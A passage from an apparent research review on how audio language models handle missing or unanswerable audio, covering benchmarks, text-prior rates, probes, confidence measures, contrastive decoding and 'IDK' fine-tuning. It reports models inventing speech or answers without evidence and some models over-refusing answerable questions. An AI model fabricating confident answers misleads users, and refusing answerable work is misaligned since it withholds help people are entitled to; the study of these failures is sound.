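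Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For knowledge questions, Soi and colleagues instruct their judge to count mishearing the clip as an error of perception rather than an invention. That distinction is sensible for studying the causes of errors, but a confident wrong answer misleads the user either way.

Their own measure has the opposite bias, because it never penalises a refusal. Qwen2.5-Omni declined roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions about environmental sound and speech, which accounts for much of its low rate. Many of those refusals were right, since nobody can identify a microphone from the sound of breaking glass. But some of the obscure questions have answers, such as the date of the atomic strike that followed Hiroshima, and a model should give those answers if it knows them.

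Models with similar refusal rates can also differ in how they reply when they don't refuse. On knowledge questions about music, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni declined almost equally often. In the remaining replies, Gemini gave its own answer more often than Qwen2.5-Omni and accepted the question's false claim less often.

The judge seems reasonably dependable. Its judgments matched those of the human annotators on 90.1% of 1,000 replies, about four points below the rate of agreement between humans. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions using disagreements on those replies, so agreement on new replies could be somewhat lower. The judge also receives a description of each clip, not the audio, so it may mark a true detail as unsupported if the description omits it.

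### Whether the most accurate models come out ahead

*AQUA-Bench* provides the best evidence from these benchmarks that more accurate models are also better at rejecting unanswerable questions. Its table allows a rank correlation, as with the masking experiment, between accuracy on the originals and conditional accuracy across the 16 models with their default prompts:

| Questions | Correct option absent | Options of the wrong kind | Question the audio can't settle |
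|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds, 16 models | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| MMAU, 16 models | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| MMAU, the 10 models above 60% accuracy | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0.07 |

All six correlations for the full set of models are positive, and the two largest exceed about 0.50, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with 16 models. On each set of questions, the correlation is weakest for the missing-evidence case.

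The relationship on MMAU comes mainly from the weakest models, which did poorly on both tasks. It disappears among the ten models that answered more than 60% of the original questions correctly. Audio Flamingo 3, the most accurate model, had the lowest conditional accuracy of the ten in two of the three cases. These ten models span only 17 points of accuracy, so a modest relationship could be hard to see. But someone choosing a model would choose among the competent ones, and the accuracy score was not a useful guide to those.

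The speech results from Zhao and colleagues show no relationship either. Across the 11 models in their table, the rank correlation between a model's average on the eight answerable tasks and its average on the two unanswerable ones is 0.02. This figure is less trustworthy than the ones above because the scoring of the noise task is doubtful.

Four of those models also appear in Soi and colleagues' test. From most to least accurate on the answerable speech tasks, they are MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-2, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. The more accurate models made unsupported claims about speech more often, at rates of 66.1%, 62.4%, 33.1% and 30.4% respectively. With only four models, this pattern could be due to chance. Qwen2-Audio's frequent refusals could also explain why it ranks last on both measures, because refusing lowers both accuracy and the fabrication rate.

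Sethu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions across the ten models that completed their longest test. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second to last on the answerable questions, at 12.0%, and first on the unanswerable ones, at 67.7%. Audio-Flamingo-Next got 20.6% of the answerable questions right and declined only 3.1% of the unanswerable ones. But no model answered more than 29% of the answerable questions correctly, so this test provides little evidence about highly accurate models.

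On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 29.0% of the answerable questions correctly, more than twice the rate of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It declined to answer 61.5% of the unanswerable ones, slightly fewer than the older model, though with 130 unanswerable questions that difference could be chance. Google changed many things between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of greater accuracy. It does show that a developer can more than double a model's accuracy on a task without visibly improving how often it declines questions when the evidence is missing.

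## Accuracy benchmarks tested with the audio removed

A high score on an audio benchmark may not predict whether a model will flag missing information, because models can answer some of the questions without listening. One question in MMAU asks for the source of a "moo" sound. A model can choose the cow without hearing anything and get the same point as a model that listened. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a score models can get without the audio.

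### How much of the score remains

Foo and colleagues ran eight open models on three benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, which cover speech, music and other sounds. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions once with the recording and once with only the written question and its options. The text-prior rate is the share of the score that remains:

text-prior rate = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio.

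Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% on MMAU with the audio and 60.9% without it, so its text-prior rate is 60.9/75.0 = 81.2%. The average rate across the eight models was between 60% and 72%, depending on the benchmark.

These rates look worse than they are, because random guessing also earns points. With four options it scores 25%, which is already 36% of the models' average score on MMAU. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer figure, shown in the last column (all values in percent):

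| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text-prior rate | Rate after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 65.1 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 60.5 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 72.1 | 42 |

The correction lowers DeSTA2.5-Audio's text-prior rate on MMAU from 43.1% to 8%, because the model scored only 28.1% without audio. It may have guessed badly or sometimes declined to answer.

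A model with a high text-prior rate may still use the recording when it has one, but the rate limits what we can conclude from its score. Of the average 68.6 points on MMAU, 39.5 came from questions that the models also got right without the audio, and 29.1 from questions that they got right only with it.

Huang and colleagues' masking experiment included four of these models, too few to establish whether models that are good at answering from the text also tend not to flag missing words. Of the four, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni have the highest text-prior rates on MMAU, and they had the lowest *R* scores on *What Do You Like?* But on SLUE-SQA-5, Audio Flamingo 3 scored slightly above Qwen2-Audio.

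### What audio training adds

Foo and colleagues also tested the text models that the audio models were built on. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni were both built on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 45.5% on MMAU from the text alone. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9%. Training on audio had apparently made Audio Flamingo 3 much better at answering questions about recordings it hadn't heard. It may have learned which sounds usually occur together, or how question writers tend to phrase the correct option.

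Training data could encourage this. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, built a training set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions and gave them to three models with 30 seconds of silence in place of each recording. At least two of the three models chose the correct option for 54.8% of the questions. If all three had guessed independently at random, that would have happened for about 16%.

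Training on such questions rewards a model for many answers it could have reached without listening. This could plausibly raise accuracy while teaching the model to answer without evidence. He and colleagues didn't test their trained models on unanswerable questions, so whether this happens is unknown.

### Speech questions

Removing the audio lowers accuracy most on questions about speech. In Foo and colleagues' test, average accuracy on MMAU fell by 27.7 points for speech, 25.6 for other sounds and 18.8 for music. On MMAU-Pro it fell by 24.7 points for speech and only 2.9 for other sounds. A model can more easily infer from a written question which animal moos than what a particular person said. Even so, the models answered 39.5% of MMAU's speech questions correctly without the audio.

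Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and had the models answer from each piece alone. Among the questions that a model got right with the whole recording but wrong without audio, the model failed on every piece for only 3.0% to 4.2%. The researchers conclude from this that most answers depend on a short stretch of audio.

That percentage is probably too low, because one lucky guess is enough to count a piece as sufficient. A model guessing at random among four options would answer correctly on at least one of five pieces 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

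The results for half-recordings are better evidence. On MMAU's speech questions, the models averaged 67.2% with the whole recording, 57.5% with half and 39.5% with none. If the evidence were always in one half and the other half were useless, we would expect an average of (67.2 + 39.5)/2, or about 53%, with half the recording. The actual average is slightly higher, and the other two benchmarks show the same pattern. If most questions had required both halves, the average would have been much closer to 39.5%.

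A short dropout can easily make a question unanswerable. Many of the half-recordings must have lacked the answer, so they were well suited to testing whether models flag missing information, but the models could earn credit only by choosing the correct option.

### A benchmark designed to require listening

Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *MedMosaic*, tried to write medical questions that models can't answer without the recording. A language model generated the questions under that instruction, and the multiple-choice ones have ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The researchers then tested three models with and without audio. These are the results in percent:

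| Model | All questions, with audio | All questions, without | Speech multiple-choice, with audio | Speech multiple-choice, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.5 | 38.1 | 66.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.8 | 30.8 | 52.7 | 11.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.1 | 21.0 | 10.7 | 9.2 |

Overall, the models kept 63%, 72% and 87% of their scores without the audio, which is no improvement on the benchmarks above. The design worked much better for speech, where Qwen2.5-Omni fell almost to chance, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored about three times chance. On lung recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher without the audio (63.3%) than with it (36.6%).

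Audio Flamingo 3 was close to chance on the speech questions even with the recording. A model that guesses both with and without the audio will have a text-prior rate near 100%, so Audio Flamingo 3's 87% is not a sign of skilful guessing. The rate is hard to interpret for any model that does badly on the full test.

Removing text cues that help models guess the answers would make a benchmark a better test of listening, but its score still wouldn't reliably show whether a model will flag missing information. The questions in *What Do You Like?* already contain no clues to the answers, yet Audio Flamingo 3 did well on the intact clips and rarely flagged the masked ones.

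### Silence and absent audio

He and colleagues replaced recordings with silence, whereas Foo and colleagues supplied no audio. A silent recording resembles what a user with a muted microphone would send. The encoder still passes the language model vectors that represent the recording, and the model could notice that it is blank and tell the user. Supplying no audio more closely resembles a failed upload. The model receives only text, and a suitable reply is that no recording has arrived.

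Foo and colleagues avoided silence because earlier work had found that it can affect a model's answers regardless of the task. When given silence in place of the audio, the five models He and colleagues tested averaged 49.8% on MMAU, where chance is 25.5%. Accuracy was again lowest on speech questions, at 42.7%.

Two models appear in both studies, and each scored almost the same on MMAU with silence as without audio. Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8% with silence and 38.3% without audio, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% and 48.7%. On MMAR, Qwen2-Audio did better with silence (33.1% against 26.0%) and Qwen2.5-Omni did much worse (32.4% against 41.3%). The studies may have used different prompts and scoring, so silence didn't necessarily cause these differences, but a result from one condition can't be used as a substitute for a result from the other.

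The studies also disagree about chance accuracy on MMAR. He et al. put it at 29.3% rather than 25%, which would make sense if some questions have fewer than four options. Their figure lowers the corrected text-prior rate for MMAR from 29% to 18%.

### When a model can decline

Most of these tests are multiple-choice and have no option for missing audio, so a model that guesses is following the prompt and has the best chance of scoring. The results show that benchmarks reward answers given without evidence, but they don't show that the same models would guess when a user forgets to attach a recording.

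MMAU-Pro also has 625 open-ended questions, which don't require the models to choose from a list of options. The models scored slightly higher on these without the audio (67.9) than with it (66.0), which would be unlikely if they had usually replied that the recording was missing. However, a fairly small text model graded the answers, and lenient grading could have inflated both scores.

The open-ended scores in *MedMosaic* have a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.7 on open-ended speech questions without the audio, but the judge averaged marks for correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity, so a clear and relevant answer could get about half marks even if it was entirely wrong.

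In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) silenced the soundtracks of short videos, kept the pictures, and asked models which category best described the sound. Models could decline by choosing "None of the above", the only correct answer for a silent clip. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 1.06% of the time, Qwen2.5-Omni 9.86% and Qwen3-Omni 11.71%.

These models could still use the video, and a model shown a barking dog can reasonably infer what the dog sounds like. But the question was about the soundtrack, and a user who asked it to check whether their microphone worked would get the wrong answer.

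Without the "None of the above" option, Gemini 2.0 Flash named the expected sound for 91.8% of the silenced clips, compared with 57.2% when the sound was on. A high accuracy score on this test therefore doesn't show that the model used the audio.

Chen and colleagues also provide a rare before-and-after comparison of one model. They retrained Qwen2.5-Omni on videos with their original soundtracks and with soundtracks swapped from other videos, so that it would learn to rely on whichever source the question asks about. The results are in percent:

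| Qwen2.5-Omni | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions about the sound | 46.6 | 88.1 |
| Chose "None of the above" when the sound was missing | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on questions about the picture | 76.7 | 94.7 |
| Chose "None of the above" when the picture was missing | 10.9 | 90.3 |

Accuracy rose sharply for both sound and pictures, but the model declined far more often when the picture was missing and stopped declining when the sound was missing. This is direct evidence against the claim that making a model more accurate will generally make it better at flagging missing information. The result covers only one model and one kind of training, and choosing "None of the above" is much simpler than explaining what is missing.

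When "None of the above" wasn't available, the retrained model named the sound matching the picture in only 16.2% of the silenced clips. It usually chose something else, so Chen and colleagues' suggestion that it still inferred sounds from visible objects can't be the whole explanation.

### Speech invented from silence

Models may invent speech even when they describe a recording in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Several models besides those described earlier did so on the two clips without speech in *MECAT*. Audio Flamingo 3 reported a voice saying "Thank you" in both clips. Baichuan-Audio described someone asking for help with a website.

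The Gemini 3 models did worse than the Gemini 2.5 models, which invented no speech. Gemini 3 Flash described a man speaking in one clip and a man counting in Spanish before a guitar began in the other. Gemini 3 Pro was right about one clip but described a hushed, urgent monologue in the other. On the benchmark's recordings of real speech, both Gemini 3 models scored higher than both Gemini 2.5 models.

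A model can therefore be better at describing speech and still invent speech when there is none. However, the prompt asked for a description of "the speech content in this audio", which implies that there is some. Models might invent speech less often if the prompt neutrally asked them to describe the recording.

### Robustness tests that expect an answer

Some benchmarks include damaged speech, but they score the model on whether it still gives the original answer. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) disrupts 2,300 spoken general-knowledge questions in nine ways, including stuttering, long pauses, white noise, music and other voices. Its score is a model's accuracy on the disrupted questions divided by its accuracy on the clean ones. A request to repeat the question lowers the score as much as a wrong answer.

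This is reasonable for most of the recordings, because people could still understand them. Human raters scored each sampled clip 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well they could make out the meaning, and the average was 0.97. The average for clips with white noise was 0.94, so at most 6% of them can have received a zero. The benchmark measures whether a model can handle difficult speech that a person could follow, so asking for a repeat would usually be over-refusal.

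Liu and colleagues report that with white noise, GPT-4o's audio model kept only 20% of its accuracy on clean speech, although it kept at least 94% under each of the other eight disruptions. The score would be the same whether the model misheard the questions and answered confidently or asked people to repeat them, a difference that matters to users.

One of the nine disruptions involves conversational repair. For example, the speaker asks for the capital of Italy, then says they meant France. The speech models kept 74% of their accuracy on average, while a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 99%. This tests whether a model can follow a user's correction, but not whether it will ask for a correction.

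Refusals also lower scores in *MedMosaic*. GPT-4o's audio model rejected 1,729 of the 9,729 heart-sound items (18%) and answered 3.2% of the full set correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Rajgarhia and colleagues attribute its low scores on body sounds mainly to refusals, but when they excluded refused and unreadable replies, its accuracy on heart sounds was still only 1.0% to 7.1%, depending on difficulty. Because its answers were so often wrong, its refusals were probably more useful to a patient, although random guesses would have scored higher.

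## Whether models detect missing evidence but answer anyway

When a model names a city that can't be heard in the recording, it may have failed to detect that the information was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Developers would need different fixes for these two faults.

If a model doesn't detect that evidence is missing, its internal state and confidence should be much the same as when the evidence is present. Telling it that it may decline should then produce refusals on answerable and unanswerable questions alike, and only better audio perception or new training would help. If the model detects the missing evidence but answers anyway, its internal state should change measurably when the evidence is missing. A simple fix such as a better prompt should then increase flagging without causing many over-refusals.

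Both explanations can be partly true. When Qwen2-Audio was allowed to decline, it declined unanswerable questions about human speech far more often than answerable ones, so it must have detected some difference between them. But it still answered most of the unanswerable ones.

### Predicting the answer from the model's internal state

Before a language model writes its first word, it converts the prompt into long lists of numbers at each layer of its network. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, although the language model may not use it.

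Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten replies from Qwen2-Audio to each of the 235 unanswerable questions about human speech, then trained probes to predict what fraction of the ten were substantive answers. They kept all questions about a passage on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the probe looked almost perfect, because it could recognise passages from the training data.

They graded the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question that the model answers than to a random one that it declines, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe reached 0.773.

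This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.671 to 0.863, because only 25 of the 235 questions counted as declined. The researchers also reported the best of 16 combinations of layer and position in the prompt, which tends to inflate the estimate. Three other combinations scored between 0.73 and 0.77, so the best result was probably not a fluke.

It is less clear what the probe detected. A language model computes the first word of its reply from its state at the last position of the prompt, so that state must contain some trace of the coming reply. The best probe read that same position. It may therefore have picked up how likely the model was to answer, rather than whether the model had detected the missing evidence. Even the best of the probes that read only the audio positions did little better than chance.

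A probe that separated answerable from unanswerable questions would be better evidence of detection. Nesterenko and colleagues deliberately avoided this because a probe could score highly by distinguishing types of question, without predicting the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues' paired clips would suit such a test, because the question and most of the recording stay the same when noise covers the answer. If a probe could distinguish the clip with the answer masked from the one with noise over an irrelevant word, and the model still named a city, then the model would clearly have failed to act on the missing information rather than failed to detect it.

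Nesterenko and colleagues propose using their probe to stop the model before it fabricates an answer. They tested it only on unanswerable questions, so we don't know how often it would wrongly stop the model from answering answerable ones.

### Why repeated sampling missed the fabrications

A common way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If *p*ⱼ is the share of replies in group *j*, the entropy is

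−Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.

Seven replies of "London" and three of "Paris" give 0.61 with natural logarithms, and ten of "London" give zero.

Semantic entropy over the same ten replies predicted which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer no better than chance (AUROC 0.506). Nesterenko and colleagues attribute this to the model's consistency, since all ten replies got the same verdict for 92% of the questions. They conclude that the model fabricated the same answer every time.

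The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. The verdict records only whether a reply was a substantive answer, so ten different fabrications would also get the same verdict. The comparison with the probe is also biased against entropy, which can't distinguish consistent refusals from consistent fabrications. A model that says ten times that the recording doesn't give the name has an entropy of zero, and so does a model that gives the same invented name ten times.

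The practical warning still holds. A developer who relies on disagreement between samples to catch fabricated answers will miss those that the model repeats.

### Which confidence measures find errors

Two larger studies tested whether confidence measures can separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) compared five measures on Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. Two use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, and two use disagreement among ten sampled answers. For the fifth, P(True), the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether the audio supports it, and record the probability the model gives to "true".

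On four ordinary benchmarks, disagreement and P(True) were consistently better than word probabilities at finding errors. On *AQUA-Bench*, a set of multiple-choice questions with faulty options or missing evidence, the ranking of these measures changed from model to model. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.82 on MMAU for all three models, but on *AQUA-Bench* it ranged from 0.52 for the smaller Qwen model to 0.89 for Audio Flamingo 3. A measure validated on answerable questions may therefore fail on unanswerable ones, much as accuracy does.

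Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four open models on five benchmarks and found that the simplest measure of confidence worked best. They told each model to start its reply with the letter of its chosen option, then used the probability of the most likely first token as the model's confidence. This gave an average AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for disagreement among ten samples. The weak results for word probabilities in the earlier study by Kuan and colleagues don't contradict this, because that study used the probability of the entire reply, including words unrelated to the choice.

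First-token confidence worked least well on *AQUA-Bench*, where it would be most useful. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 across the four models, compared with 0.83 on MMAU.

When Qwen2.5-Omni was asked whether the audio supported its answer, its responses separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.910 on *AQUA-Bench*, but between 0.525 and 0.737 on the other benchmarks. The *AQUA-Bench* result is some of the best evidence that a model can detect missing information but answer anyway. It doesn't generalise across models, though. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 0.270, well below chance, so it tended to rate its wrong answers as better supported than its right ones. Many *AQUA-Bench* questions are also recognisable as unanswerable from their wording, unlike questions about a masked word.

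Models also seem unable to use an uncertainty score when given one. Grace and Wang showed models their previous answers along with one of their own uncertainty scores and let them revise. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 points when the models reasoned first. Grace and Wang tested revision rather than refusal, so a score might still help a model decide when to decline.

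### How little confidence changes without the audio

Grace and Wang also removed the recordings but kept the questions and answer options. Average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 39.9%. The entropy of the first token rose by only 0.016, on a scale where 1 means every token in the model's vocabulary is equally likely.

The number is small partly because of that scale. A model choosing among five letters cannot score near 1, and the average with the audio was only about 0.058, so the rise without it was more than a quarter. Disagreement among ten samples rose by a similar proportion, from about 0.54 to 0.67. With natural logarithms, 0.67 is the entropy of a six-to-four split between two options. The models were somewhat less sure without the recording, but typically far from indifferent among the options.

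Without the audio, first-token confidence also became worse at predicting errors, with its AUROC falling by 0.108. Asking the models whether the audio supported their answers gave an AUROC of 0.516, close to chance. Removing the question but keeping the audio had much less effect, lowering accuracy by 3.5 points and the AUROC by 0.010. This is probably because a model can often choose the right answer by comparing the options with the audio.

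These results are consistent with models failing to detect that the recording is missing, but they don't establish it. First-token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the answer letters. A model could detect that it had received no recording and still put most of its probability on one letter, because most of the questions had no option for declining and the wording made one answer more plausible. A better measure would be the probability that the model assigns to a reply saying that the recording is missing.

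Open-ended questions avoid the forced choice, and semantic entropy did better on them than in Nesterenko and colleagues' experiment. Grace and Wang tested the same model, Qwen2-Audio, on an open-ended version of *AQUA-Bench*, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.771. They used it to separate right from wrong replies across a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, which allows entropy to detect errors when the model is unsure. So the claim that sampling cannot detect Qwen2-Audio's errors holds for one set of questions and one definition of error.

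The models' average score on *AQUA-Bench* also rose from 49.9% to 59.4% when Grace and Wang removed the answer options. They suggest that models can abstain more easily in their own words. But the open-ended version had no items with absent or mismatched options, and its prompts for questions that don't fit the recording included a hint about abstaining. Either change could account for the rise.

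### Prompts that direct attention to the evidence

If models detect missing evidence but fail to act on it, an instruction to consider the evidence should help. In *AQUA-Bench*, Kuan and Lee added instructions to choose "None of the above" if no listed answer was right, or "Unanswerable" if the audio lacked the necessary details. They report that every model improved.

They also told three models to reason step by step about whether the audio made the question answerable. For animal sounds, these were the shares of spoiled questions that each model rejected, in percent, counting only those whose originals it had answered correctly:

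| Model | Correct option absent, before | After | Evidence missing, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.5 | 59.1 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.7 | 31.9 | 0.7 | 35.1 |
| BALSa-MA | 74.9 | 96.9 | 79.5 | 88.9 |

Kuan and Lee conclude that the models have a latent ability to recognise unanswerable questions but usually choose an option unless guided. With a guiding prompt, Qwen2.5-Omni improved most on items where only the list of options is faulty. It gained three points on items with missing evidence, where it had little room to improve. The prompt therefore mostly weakened the model's tendency to choose from a list.

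Part of that habit may come from a bias against the letter E, where the benchmark always puts the option for declining. When Grace and Wang moved the correct answer through all the positions, Audio Flamingo 3 was right 54.5% of the time when the answer was at A to D and 19.7% when it was at E. The model's near-zero scores on the original benchmark are probably due largely to this bias, but a voice assistant would never need to say "E".

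*AQUA-Bench* doesn't report how the reasoning prompt affected accuracy on answerable questions. Its results table repeats the original accuracies unchanged. Kuan and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect, using a different prompt that had the model describe the audio and then reason step by step. On MMAR, accuracy fell for all three models, by 5 points for the two Qwen models and 9 for Audio Flamingo 3. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 lost 10 points and the larger Qwen model gained 4. On SAKURA, a benchmark of questions that may need several steps, all three models gained between 4 and 7 points.

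Having the model reason only when it seems unsure can limit the drawbacks of reasoning. With this rule, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 74% on MMAU, compared with 75% when answering directly and 65% when always reasoning, and it used about a quarter as many tokens as when always reasoning. The rule would not help with a fabrication that the model repeats every time, because the model would not seem unsure and so would not reason.

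### Reasoning about the answer and reasoning about the evidence

Reasoning does not always make a model more cautious. In *AbstentionBench*, extra reasoning training made text models more accurate on reasoning problems but worse at abstaining. An image study helps reconcile this result with the gains in *AQUA-Bench*, because it tried both kinds of reasoning on the same model.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, took questions about exam images and long documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for instance by hiding part of an image, removing a page or asking about something the image can't settle. These are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in percent:

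| Condition | Accuracy, exam images | Declined when unanswerable, exam images | Accuracy, documents | Declined when unanswerable, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.7 | 1.2 | 67.3 | 17.0 |
| Reason step by step | 68.0 | 1.6 | 67.8 | 15.7 |
| Warning about wrong answers | 59.7 | 41.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| Reason about the evidence first | 64.3 | 62.8 | 46.4 | 82.8 |
| Second copy checks the answer | 38.2 | 82.9 | 46.2 | 85.2 |

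Prompting for ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on exam images by seven points but left abstention near zero. GPT-5 and an open Qwen model also abstained on fewer than 5% of the unanswerable questions under that prompt. Sonnet abstained on most of them when it first had to reason about whether the evidence was available. Abstention therefore seems to depend more on what the model reasons about than on how much it reasons. The text models' training rewarded reaching an answer, which may explain why it made them abstain less.

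The warning's effect supports the idea that the model detects missing evidence but fails to act on it. The warning told the model that wrong answers had consequences but gave it no new information about the image, and abstention on unanswerable exam questions rose by about 40 points. The published totals imply that the model also declined about 5% of the answerable ones. On documents, it declined 71% of the unanswerable questions and about 9% of the answerable ones. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would have declined both equally often.

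The other two methods lowered accuracy more. Reasoning about the evidence reduced it by 21 points on documents, and having a second copy of the model approve or veto each answer reduced it by about the same amount on both sets.

Some failures persisted even with the warning. With step-by-step reasoning added, Sonnet declined 78.5% of the exam questions that the researchers had reworded to be unanswerable, but only 26.2% of those where they had masked or cropped the image. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when the problem is explicit and try to recover the answer when some of the evidence remains. A word covered by noise is much more like the cropped image. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that most audio models scored higher when noise covered more of the sentence. So when only a small part of the evidence is missing, failure to detect the gap remains a good explanation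 for why models answer anyway.

### Subtracting what the model would say without the audio

Another approach leaves the prompt and the model alone and changes how the program chooses each word. At every step, a language model gives each possible next word a score. Contrastive decoding computes the scores a second time under worse conditions and subtracts them:

new score = γ × (original score) − δ × (score under worse conditions).

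In audio-aware decoding, the second set of scores comes from the same prompt without the recording. Soi and colleagues set γ to 2 and δ to 1. As an invented example, suppose a user asks how many times the cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. With the audio, the model gives "twice" a score of 5 and "there" (the start of "there is no cat") a score of 4. Without it, the scores are 5 and 1. The new scores are 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 for "twice" and 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 for "there", so the model corrects the user. The method penalises words that the question alone makes likely.

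Soi and colleagues compared this with three methods from research on images and text, using eight open models and the 12,000 misleading questions of *MISHAP-Bench*. The table gives the average change across the eight models in the share of replies with unsupported claims, in percentage points:

| Method | Where the subtracted scores come from | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-aware decoding | The prompt without the recording | −10.9 |
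| Visual contrastive decoding | The recording with added noise | −1.3 |
| Decoding by contrasting layers | An earlier layer of the same model | −0.6 |
| Minimal test-time intervention | An added instruction to ignore the audio, only when the model is unsure | +1.8 |

Audio-aware decoding lowered the overall rate for all eight models, but by very different amounts. Kimi-Audio's fell from 50.5% to 32.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 36.1% to 35.9%. Every model improved on questions about what a speech recording contains, with the average rate falling from 44% to 31%.

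These gains favour the explanation that models detect missing evidence but fail to act on it. The model's scores already reflected the difference the recording made, but the usual way of choosing words let the question's wording override it. The method that intervenes only when the model is unsure raised the rate of unsupported claims about speech content for all eight models. As Soi and colleagues point out, a rule based on uncertainty does not correct confident errors.

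Subtraction may help less when a word is masked. If noise covers "Boston", removing the influence of the question makes the most predictable city less likely, but nothing in the noise favours another city or an admission that the word is inaudible. The model might just make a less obvious guess. Soi and colleagues' results don't cover this case.

Because the evaluation measure never penalises refusals, some of the improvement could come from models declining more often, and how much this hurts performance on ordinary answerable questions is unknown. The method also computes two sets of scores for each word, which could delay replies in a live conversation.

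### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, made an early attempt to teach an audio model to decline to answer. They asked Qwen2-Audio each of the 1,000 questions in a subset of MMAU five times. If the model was right all five times, they kept the correct answer as the training target. Otherwise they replaced it with "IDK", for "I don't know". They did this for 63.5% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on these targets, using one kind of audio (speech, music or other sounds) and testing on the other two. For comparison, they added a line to the prompt telling the model without fine-tuning to output "IDK" if it didn't know.

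They needed a score that a model couldn't raise by refusing at random. An earlier reliability score had this flaw. If a model that is right half the time randomly declines a fifth of all questions, its score rises from 50% to 56%. Ma and colleagues' Reliability Gain Index compares two proportions. Let *a* be the share of originally correct answers that the model no longer gives after the change, and *b* the share of originally wrong answers that it no longer gives. Then

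RGI = log(*b*/*a*).

If a model refuses at random, *a* and *b* are equal and the index is zero. A positive index means the model dropped a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

The prompt scored 0.16 overall and fine-tuning scored 0.26, using base-10 logarithms. Both scores should be somewhat higher, because the formula requires shares of the right or wrong answers, and the published proportions are shares of all questions. Following the formula gives about 0.26 for the prompt and 0.34 for fine-tuning.

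The index also mixes refusals with answers that merely changed. If a model switches from a right option to a wrong one, the index treats this as excessive caution. The published totals are detailed enough to separate the refusals. These are the results for speech questions, in percent:

| Speech questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined, of those originally right | Declined, of those originally wrong |
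|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.8 | 49.2 | – | – |
| "IDK" prompt | 43.8 | 41.7 | 13.0 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on other audio | 47.9 | 38.1 | 8.9 | 19.2 |

The prompt lowered accuracy on speech by seven points, and the model's refusals were almost indiscriminate. The same prompt worked much better on environmental sounds, where the model declined 9.9% of the questions it had originally got right and 30.8% of those it had got wrong. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on speech by three points, and the model declined twice as large a share of the questions it had got wrong.

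The effect of the prompt also depended on the model. Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy barely changed, from 48.8% to 48.1%. SALMONN, another open audio model, became so cautious that its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 18.3% overall and from 30.6% to 8.4% on speech. Developers therefore can't assume a prompt that works with one model will be safe with another.

The index was positive for every pairing of training and test audio, ranging from 0.15 for a model trained on music and tested on speech to 0.36 for one trained on music and tested on other sounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that awareness of reliability is a "meta ability" that transfers between kinds of audio. The evidence supports some transfer, but all the questions came from one benchmark, MMAU, and shared a multiple-choice format, so the model may have learned to recognize hard MMAU questions.

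### Lack of skill and missing input

Every MMAU question is supposed to be answerable from its recording. The "IDK" labels in Ma and colleagues' training data therefore mark questions that Qwen2-Audio couldn't answer reliably, not recordings that lack the answer. Judged by whether a human listener could answer the question, each "IDK" in their test was an over-refusal, although many prevented a wrong answer.

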